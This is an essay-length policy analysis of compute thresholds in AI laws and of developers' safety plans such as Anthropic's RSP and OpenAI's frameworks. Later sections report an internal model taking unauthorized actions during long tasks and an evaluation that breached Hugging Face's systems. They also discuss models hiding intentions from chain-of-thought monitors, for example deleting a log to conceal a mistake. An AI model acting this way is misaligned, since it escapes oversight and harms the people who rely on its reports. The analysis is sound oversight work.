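Prediction could also fail if small differences grow. If the difference between two almost identical assistants doubled every session, it would be about 1,000 times larger after ten sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only three or four sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. They claim only that AI systems could plausibly behave this way and that experiments should test whether they do.

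If it proves true, developers could limit how much a system learns before they reset or retest it, and pause its learning when the monitor's predictions become unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would be voluntary. A company whose product improves with use would have a strong commercial reason to set loose limits.

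## What follows for regulation

Before governments can make safety measures compulsory, they have to decide which companies and systems a law covers. Since 2023 they have mostly done this by setting thresholds for the number of operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) used to train a model. These thresholds are the clearest example of a rule that assumes a particular way of developing AI, because they work well only while training computation largely determines what a model can do.

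Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about $1.9\times10^{20}$ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, $10^{25}$ operations would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, and $10^{26}$ would take about 530,000.

### Three laws and what they count

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for training a model. Companies whose training runs exceeded it had to notify the government, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the model's weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The order did not specify which stages of training to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that there was no agreed standard for this, and that estimates usually covered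 only the final pretraining run.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

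California's SB 53 again uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025).

| Law | Line | What counts towards it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | $10^{26}$ | Computation used to train the model, with no list of stages | Revoked in January 2025 |
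| EU AI Act, 2024 | $10^{25}$ | Everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning | In force |
| California SB 53, 2025 | $10^{26}$ | The original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force |

None of these laws counts the computation that people use when they run the model after its release.

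Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York and Illinois have adopted California's figure, and that a draft federal law would do the same. Europe amended its AI Act in July 2026, but the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 51* page includes those amendments and still gives the threshold as $10^{25}$.

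### One model on both sides of the line

Suppose a company uses $8.5\times10^{25}$ operations to pretrain a model and another $2\times10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning. The total of $1.05\times10^{26}$ is above California's threshold, but the model would fall below it if the law counted only pretraining.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining computation. Scaling laws related a model's performance to its pretraining, and measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would have been impractical. Fine-tuning also usually added only about 1% to the pretraining computation. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14%. At 1%, the model in the example would reach only $8.6\times10^{25}$ and stay below the threshold under either definition.

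If later training adds a fraction $r$ to the pretraining computation, the choice of definition matters for every model whose pretraining falls between

$$\frac{10^{26}}{1+r}\quad\text{and}\quad 10^{26}$$

With $r$ at 1%, that range starts at $9.9\times10^{25}$, so it contains hardly any models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that industry observers now put post-training at 10% to 20% of total compute. At 20%, $r$ is 25% and the range starts at $8\times10^{25}$. If developers used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it would start at $5\times10^{25}$. Heim and Koessler's advice was reasonable when they gave it, but one of their reasons weakened within about a year.

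California avoided this problem by counting reinforcement learning, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that remain. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? Does an experimental technique count if it didn't improve the model? If a model above the threshold produces a more efficient design, is a smaller model built to that design also covered? Legislators could answer all of these, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have reason to prefer whichever answers kept them below the threshold.

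European rules are clearer about synthetic training data. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count the computation they use to generate such data.

The European Commission also treats companies that modify somebody else's model as providers of a general-purpose model, but only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. Most customers who fine-tune a model will use far less. But the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much computation as pretraining, about a ninth of that threshold. A company could probably make a similar change to another developer's model without taking on a provider's duties.

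### Where developers spend inference compute

Counting the compute used in every stage of training still leaves out the compute a model uses to answer users. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Toby Ord, 2025) argues that the consequences of scaling inference compute depend on whether it is used mainly to answer users after release or to train the next model.

He offers a rule of thumb for the first case. Measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten),

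$$\text{effective scale}=\text{pretraining}+0.7\times\text{extra inference}$$

Suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{24}$ operations, well below every threshold, and a customer then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The formula gives $24+0.7\times4=26.8$, or about $6\times10^{26}$ operations. Ord says such a model might perform like one trained with $10^{27}$ operations, ten times California's limit.

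This won't happen on every task. Extra thinking helps most when a program can check the answer or when the task would take a person a long time. Many techniques also stop improving after a certain amount of computation. But Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, so developers were already raising these limits.

Adding inference compute to the legal count would create a different problem, because the threshold would then depend on how someone used a model, whereas a training threshold identifies a dangerous model regardless of use. The same model could be above the threshold for a bank that pays for long reasoning and below it for a student who wants quick answers. Ord suggests keeping the $10^{26}$ limit and adding a lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$, for models post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits that this is more complicated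 and less clear-cut.

Some dangers would shrink, however. If each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, a company's chips can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day it finishes a new model. Anyone who stole a model's weights, or downloaded openly available ones, would still have to pay to run them. The first systems to match people at some job might cost more than the people, which would give researchers time to study the systems before they spread. A government that responded to reasoning models only by lowering its threshold would miss these changes, some of which make other rules less urgent.

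The second case is harder to assess. A company could use a reasoning model to write thousands of proofs and computer programs, then pretrain its next model on the best ones. Training thresholds would still work fairly well, because the company would again be putting more computation into training. A law like Europe's would also count the computation used to generate this synthetic data.

But a company might also repeat the process many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with a model $M_0$ that suggested moves in the board game Go. A search program used these suggestions to look many moves ahead, which made the combination a much better player than $M_0$ alone. After 25,000 games between two copies of this combination, DeepMind trained a new model, $M_1$, to predict the moves the combination had chosen. $M_1$ alone played better than $M_0$ alone, and search improved it further, so DeepMind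 could repeat the process.

Ord thinks that a similar loop for general AI could lead to explosive growth in capability, though nobody knows whether it would work outside areas like games and mathematics, where good answers are easy to tell from bad ones. This could all happen inside a company before it released anything. A law based on the amount of computation used might apply, but tests required only before release would come too late.

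### Too many models and too few

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why pretraining was convenient for regulators. It took huge numbers of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so only a few companies could do it, and governments could identify them. American restrictions on chip exports relied on this bottleneck. Scaling laws also gave a rough idea of how good the next model would be.

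Caputo calls the best performance that companies can reach by scaling pretraining alone the *pretraining frontier*. If a shortage of good data stops the leaders at this frontier, more companies can catch up, and they will then compete through various other methods. Regulators would have to watch more companies doing less predictable things. Caputo wants governments to require more openness from developers, build up their own expertise, and monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms as well as training.

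He was writing when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and he acknowledged that people disagreed about what this meant. Training computation has kept growing since then. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 became the first model above $10^{26}$ operations in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass Europe's lower threshold within months.

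A training computation threshold meant for a handful of exceptional models will soon cover many ordinary ones, while small reasoning models stay below it. OpenAI's o1-mini was better at coding and mathematics than many larger models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly would not have met the $10^{26}$ threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Raising the threshold would exclude some ordinary models but also more models like o1-mini, and lowering it would do the reverse, so no single number fixes both problems.

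### Checking models while they run

Governments could instead regulate models while people use them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 ways to do this, grouped into monitoring what a model does, verifying claims about it and enforcing limits on it. One verification method is to read the model's chain of thought. Fifteen of the 20 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially.

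This is encouraging, but a high rating means only that the technology exists, and Ansari assigned the ratings himself. When a second person rated seven of the methods, the two agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious about the other two. The ratings also assume a cooperative company and users without great technical resources. Ansari found no method adequate against a government determined to misuse a model it was running. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model, although a cloud company's external controls may still work.

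Checking individual requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does. Methods for monitoring inference can also go out of date. For example, reading chains of thought would no longer work if models stopped reasoning in words. Regulating inference would close a gap in today's laws, but legislators would still have to guess how people will build and run AI.

### A crude filter is still useful

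Heim and Koessler want governments to use training computation as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler do not claim that training computation measures danger precisely.

Training computation is a suitable measure for deciding which models to regulate because a developer can estimate it before training begins. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. A company that uses less computation to avoid regulation will generally get a weaker model. Small companies can't afford enormous training runs, so regulation based on computation mostly doesn't affect them.

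Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a similar case by looking at the alternatives. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be ruinously expensive for many startups. Regulators could instead use a model's number of users as the trigger, but nobody knows that number until after release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, a thorough test costs $1 million per model, and the filter selects 20 models for testing. Testing then costs $20 million instead of $1 billion. If five of the 1,000 models are dangerous and one of those is a small reasoning model, the filter misses the small one and catches the other four. Whether the saving justifies the risk depends on how much harm the missed model could do and how often dangerous models fall below the filter's threshold. The case for the filter gets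 weaker as small models improve.

When Transformer was writing, soon after o1 came out, the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation. That seems to have stopped being true by August 2025, if Epoch AI is right that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Transformer had already suggested that, in such cases, legislators could also count computation used for reinforcement learning or inference, or cover any model whose abilities match those of models above the training-computation threshold. It called this "a bit of a fudge", but said that a fast-moving industry sometimes needs one.

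Europe's power to designate models below the threshold is a sensible compromise of this kind. It lets the Commission act on a small but dangerous model without changing the law. But someone has to notice the model first, and Caputo doubts that the EU's AI Office has the resources to monitor many more models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold, at $10^{23}$ operations, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. Much like Heim and Koessler, they call training computation an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present, and they warn that the approach may change.

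### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that applies to any new technology. When a technology is young, governments can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

European legislators chose the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations before anyone had released a reasoning model, so they acted with little information. If they had waited until 2026, they would have known about reasoning models and agents, but they would have been regulating companies with far more customers, money and influence. People who disagree about AI rules often agree that changes in training and deployment are unpredictable, but disagree about whether it is worse to regulate with little information or to wait until companies are more powerful.

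The dilemma is less rigid than it sounds, because a government can require companies to provide information instead of waiting for it. Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct easily. By this standard, requiring companies to report what they are doing is a safer early step than setting detailed rules for how they must test their models.

### Waiting before fixing the rules

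Dwarkesh Patel expects continual learning to make pre-release checks meaningless, but he thinks acting too early is the greater danger. He argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a safety law written now could entrench an outdated or even counterproductive approach. If governments want safety checks, he would have them inspect AI companies every month or quarter instead of before each release.

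Governments that wait may lose leverage without learning much. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so a regulator with no legal powers in 2026 could know little more by 2028. A serious accident might also happen before any rules are in place. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who share many of Patel's doubts about rules tied to particular models, argue that one of the main purposes of regulating advanced AI now is to help governments understand the risks before those risks are obvious.

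Patel's proposal for inspections is a reasonable reply. Inspections would give the government information while assuming very little about how companies train their models. But inspectors need legal authority to enter a company and demand answers, so legislators would have to pass a law fairly soon. Patel is therefore arguing for a different kind of early rule.

A company that updated its model as often as Cursor can would release hundreds of versions in a quarter, so inspectors making regular visits would learn little from testing the version in use that day. They would do better to examine how the company decides that an update is safe, and whether its records show that it followed its own procedure.

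### Rules that expect revision

Another response is to act early and plan to correct the mistakes. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. The Act empowers the Commission to do this through a *delegated act*, without a new law. The Commission can change the number of operations, and it can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

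California's SB 53 has a weaker mechanism. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the department can only make recommendations to the legislature. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust definitions by regulation, one of several changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents.

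Regulators who have the power to revise a rule may not use it. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief EU governments on updating the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. As of April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to one.

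Revising a rule can also make it fit practice less well. New York's law originally covered distilled models, like the small ones DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. In March 2026 the state dropped that provision to match California's wording. The change gave companies simpler rules but made distilled models easier to overlook.

The best argument for leaving the threshold unchanged is that companies need some stability. They plan large training runs months ahead, and a threshold that changed after every new technique would be nearly as hard to follow as one that never changed. Europe can also use its power of designation while the threshold stays the same. These are good reasons to revise slowly, but not to put off the decision indefinitely. A law could make delay harder by letting the threshold expire on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it and explains why.

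Maldonado would go further and define advanced models by their capabilities, with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation regularly updating the definition. Europe already compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as AI improves. Maldonado's definition would stay current, but developers might not know whether the law covered a model until they had trained and tested it. California's reviewers must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies, and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favour defining advanced models by training computation, even if capability tests would identify dangerous models better.

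### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that would cover any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on computation, regardless of its models' properties. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI.

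Such a law would have covered OpenAI before and after it released o1, and the duties it imposed could have extended to o1-mini. The law could also address risks that have little to do with any particular model, such as employees who might sabotage safety systems. A new training method would rarely change which companies the law covered, and that is a great advantage if nobody can predict the method.

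Some important changes may happen outside the company that developed the model. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then adapts the model for insurers. Over months of use, the model learns from an insurance agent's work to discriminate against clients, though the agent never intended this. The agent caused the change without understanding the technology, and the developer, which does understand it, no longer controls what the model learns. A law governing the developer's conduct before release could miss the problem. Regulating particular models would be even harder, since there might eventually be at least as many versions as users.

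If a developer keeps each customer's version of a model on its own computers, a law can require it to limit what those versions learn and to watch for dangerous changes. Wilf-Townsend suggests regulating how developers allow their models to change, though he warns that continuous monitoring of individual versions could threaten privacy. If customers run and retrain models on their own machines, the developer has much less control, and the law would need to place some duties on those customers or on the software companies between them and the developer.

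A spending threshold could also miss a small company that finds an inexpensive way to build a dangerous model. This is less worrying while the most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but planners can't rule out cheaper methods. A power to designate particular companies, like Europe's power to designate models, would help.

SB 53 combines both approaches. When it became law, few models had been trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and its revenue test limited the main duties to the largest companies. These companies must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody could soon die or be seriously hurt. These duties depend very little on how developers train their models, so they could still apply after many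 changes in practice.

California's law requires developers to report critical incidents only for models above the compute threshold, and encourages them to report incidents with smaller models. A company could therefore have to report an incident with its largest model but not the same incident with a smaller reasoning model that was just as capable. The legislature could close this gap, without having to predict new training methods, by requiring the companies the law already covers to report critical incidents with all their models.

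## What follows for developers' safety plans

Company safety plans are easier to rewrite than laws, so they should cope better with changes in how AI is trained and deployed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides the longest record of a company trying to adapt its plan to such changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, reports that the policy was the first of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

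### Leaving the later levels blank

The original policy was a set of *if-then commitments*, promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running on their own. It required security that ordinary criminals were unlikely to defeat, and tests in which experts tried hard to extract dangerous help from the model. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

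In 2023, Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined, predicting that definitions written then "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It promised instead to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to define each later level before training a model at the level below. Anthropic thus accepted that nobody could specify future methods several years in advance, but its plan was meant to work anyway, because it only required Anthropic to stay one level ahead.

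The levels it did define relied on detailed assumptions about how models are developed. To decide whether a model belonged in ASL-3, testers had to consider what it could do after extra post-training that cost less than 1% as much as its training. They also had to repeat their tests each time *effective compute*, a measure that combines additional computation with better training techniques, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning when a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would then still be a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next.

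Anthropic kept these numbers for about a year. In October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1, it replaced the 1% and the factor of six with more general requirements. It explained that specific testing methods can become outdated as research advances, and that nobody could yet say confidently how large the safety margin should be. The 1% figure would soon have looked much too low, because R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used nearly four times that share. Testers who stopped at 1% might not have discovered how well the base model could learn to reason.

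Anthropic's first review of its own compliance similarly found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, although the company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Anthropic also extended the deadline for repeating tests from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to rush.

### What version 3.0 changed

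Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It now set out safeguards only for the next level beyond its current models, instead of the next two. It also replaced its commitment to security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights with a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

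Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 version of its policy let it loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional, but that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in 2023, had called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

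Anthropic added two kinds of document to make up for what it removed. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for threats. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Some goals are quite modest. By April, Anthropic had met one by launching a set of security research projects, then replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects.

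Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They describe what the company's models can do, how they might cause catastrophic harm, what safeguards are in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. They also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research autonomously. An outside expert has to review a report in only two cases: when it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

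### Four reasons for one rewrite

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it could not anticipate what safeguards would suit models far beyond the current ones. By 2026 it had decided that listing controls for future levels was "overly rigid". It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, such as that its models will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and lets the developer choose how to make that true.

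Measurement was a separate problem. Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help an amateur make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were also ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available.

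Defining a threshold by effects instead of by method does not avoid this problem. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Suppose computation and algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold improvement. Some readers thought Anthropic meant doubling its researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly accelerated research but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady.

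The remaining reasons are competition and politics. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It had hoped that governments would step in by the time models reached the higher levels, but US politics had shifted towards prioritising competitiveness and growth.

Unpredictability explains the form of the new policy fairly well, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, no competitor is close behind, and it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise doesn't depend on any particular training method or safeguard. Anthropic could have made it without the condition about competitors, but it chose not to because of the competition. The most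 demanding security standard was also clear. The research organisation RAND had described what it would take to stop the most capable governments and concluded that this was not currently possible.

Anthropic says its old policy no longer worked because of ambiguous measurements, the political climate, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It doesn't list unpredictability, but unpredictability made some of these problems worse, because a company can't budget for ASL-4 safeguards, or persuade others to adopt them, if nobody has written down what they are.

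### When is a rigid promise worth making?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, argues more generally against rigid commitments. In his view, a binding promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company anticipated the future well, but otherwise it can get in the way of doing the right thing.

We can put this in a simple formula. Let $p$ be the chance that the promise will fit the circumstances when it applies, $b$ the benefit of being bound if it does, and $c$ the cost of being bound if it doesn't. The promise is worth making if

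$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the benefit of being rightly bound by a promise equals the harm of being wrongly bound, the company needs to be more than 50% confident that it will be rightly bound. If the harm is three times the benefit, it needs to be more than 75% confident. The harder it is to foresee how AI will develop, the fewer promises meet this threshold.

Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted judgement inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a pause, possibly for years, so there was strong pressure to find that it had not. He felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A Risk Report should be easier to write honestly because an alarming conclusion does not automatically stop the company's work.

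His critics reply that a developer can loosen a flexible rule just when the rule would prevent something profitable. This affects $b$ in the formula, because a promise is most valuable when the company would otherwise be strongly tempted to do the wrong thing. If the benefit of being bound is three times the cost, a promise is worth making even at 26% confidence. People who agree about how predictable AI is can therefore still disagree about rigid promises, because they trust the companies to different degrees.

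The dates give the critics some support. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. In May it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without having defined ASL-4, and it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher, a threshold that would have required a formal argument about the risks of misaligned goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. OpenAI had also loosened its rules. According to Fortune (2025), it once refused to release any model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it said it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

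Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are convincing. For example, it argued that the main biological danger came from many people getting access to a model without safeguards, and that an employee who stole the model was unlikely to give that many people access. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model, even though it had concluded that the policy did not require one. We can't tell from the timing alone whether a company is learning or making excuses. People study a rule most closely when it is about to apply to them, so a company would tend to revise its rules then in either case.

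Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and came to see it more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but used the exception, it would have had an incentive to understate how much risk its own models added. They think that dropping the promise openly was better than either. They still expect a drawback, because a report admitting to unacceptable risk will attract much less attention than a pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

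Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later OpenAI paused some of its training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, and that an unreleased model called Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. This is the best example so far of an if-then commitment affecting a company's decisions. But the pause lasted only two weeks and covered one kind of training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and gave a serious security incident as another reason for urgency.

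### Trouble before release

Many safety checks focus on a model's public release, but OpenAI's two best-known failures of 2026 began before release.

When OpenAI tried out its model for long-running tasks among its own staff, the model sometimes took unauthorized actions to finish its work. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sequences of actions. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of losing track of an instruction at each step. The chance that it is still following the instruction is 98% after 20 steps, but only 37% after 1,000. An excellent score on a short test could therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves when left to work overnight.

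Training the model to remember instructions helped it behave well for longer. The monitor that OpenAI added can also pause a session until a person has looked at it. OpenAI reports that when it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI judged the severity itself, and replaying known failures can't show how well the monitor would catch new ones.

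The second failure, in July, was a breach of Hugging Face's live systems during an evaluation of cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI then changed its training, monitoring and containment. A rule requiring developers to test for dangerous skills before release could not have prevented the breach, because it came from such a test.

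In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its process for assessing severe risks to models deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases". After the July incident, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. It used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. This was sensible, but DeepSeek's early failures with small models show that a small run can be a poor guide to a large one.

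At least some developers had foreseen that a model could be dangerous before its release. In 2023 Anthropic's policy already mentioned a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". For ASL-3 models, it required the company to log all internal use, including reinforcement learning, and to watch for unexpected attempts to act in the real world. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three company policies it compared typically called for testing during training as well as before and after deployment. The Hugging Face incident is therefore weak evidence that such problems are unforeseeable, though it suggests that a company can know about a kind of risk for years without protecting itself well enough against it. The failures of the long-running model are better evidence that some problems are hard to foresee, since they surprised the people who had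 designed the tests.

In late September OpenAI proposed requiring a *safety case* before frontier reinforcement learning continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in industries where failures can kill people. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to make the argument much earlier than deployment, while they are still deciding whether to continue training.

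A safety case suits an unpredictable technology because the rule, that a developer must argue convincingly that its system is safe, can stay the same when the methods change. A developer training a chatbot might argue that the model has no access to tools. A developer training an agent would have to argue that the agent cannot leave its test environment, and show what happened when people tried to help it get out. Anthropic's new recommendations also call for a convincing argument. The weakness of this rule is that somebody has to decide what is convincing, and if the developer both writes and judges the case, the critics' objection to flexible policies applies here too. Even a careful argument can rest on an assumption that nobody noticed.

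### Reading the chain of thought

A safety case might rely on a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought. If the model writes that it plans to delete a log to hide its mistake, the monitor can stop it before it acts. This works only if the model reasons in words and those words reflect what it will do. Both conditions depend on how the developer trains the model.

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and a large group of colleagues from AI companies, universities and nonprofits argued for this safeguard in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that today's models have to write out their intermediate steps to solve sufficiently hard problems, much as people need paper for long division, so at least some of the reasoning that matters should be visible. For easier actions, a model may not need to write anything down.

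"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, or chain of thought. If developers reward only correct results, the reasoning may gradually drift into shorthand that people can't follow. If they reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to keep its bad intentions out of the text. Future models might also reason in internal signals instead of words. The paper recommended that developers measure how well monitors can use the chain of thought, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model.

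By April 2026 OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which should make it harder for them to hide something deliberately. But a developer can weaken the safeguard by accident. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a second-hand account on a community website, says OpenAI disclosed that it had inadvertently graded the chains of thought of several released models during reinforcement learning, against its own policy. OpenAI reportedly found no clear evidence of harm.

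In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, the released version of the model that had contributed to the company's August pause. The position paper had warned about this kind of change 14 months earlier. The decrease alone does not show which of the paper's causes was responsible, or that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become useless.

A developer can measure how much protection it is losing. Suppose testers set up 100 situations in which a model misbehaves. A monitor that sees only the model's actions catches 60 of them, and one that also reads the chain of thought catches 90, so the reasoning adds 30. If the two monitors catch 60 and 70 with the next model, the reasoning adds only 10, and the second monitor misses 30 cases instead of 10. A developer whose plan depends on reading the chain of thought could decide in advance how small this difference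 may become before it has to add another safeguard. It would not need to predict whether shorthand, concealment or a new design would cause the decline.

### Writing down what a plan assumes

The same approach works for other parts of a plan. Google DeepMind has stated the main assumptions behind its plan. A developer could go further by naming an observation that would show when each assumption about how AI is trained and deployed no longer holds. The table gives examples based on changes that have already happened or begun.

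| Assumption | Observation that would void it | What the developer would then do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap post-training reveals most of what a model can learn to do | More post-training keeps producing large gains | Test with as much post-training as a capable misuser could afford |
| Short tests show how a model behaves in long sessions | It breaks more instructions as sessions get longer | Test for as long as people will use it |
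| Serious harm can happen only after release | A model in training or testing reaches an outside system | Stop similar runs until somebody has fixed the containment |
| The chain of thought reveals planned misbehaviour | Reading it adds little to what a monitor catches | Restrict what the model can access |
| People use the same system that testers examined | The system keeps notes or changes its weights | Retest it with what it has learned |

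A specific assumption can be useful even if it is wrong. Anthropic's 1% figure quickly became outdated, but because the company had written it down, anyone could compare it with what developers were spending on post-training. It is much harder to notice that a promise to test "thoroughly" has gone out of date. Karnofsky's objection applies mainly to rigid responses, so a developer could keep its observations precise while leaving itself more room to decide how to respond.

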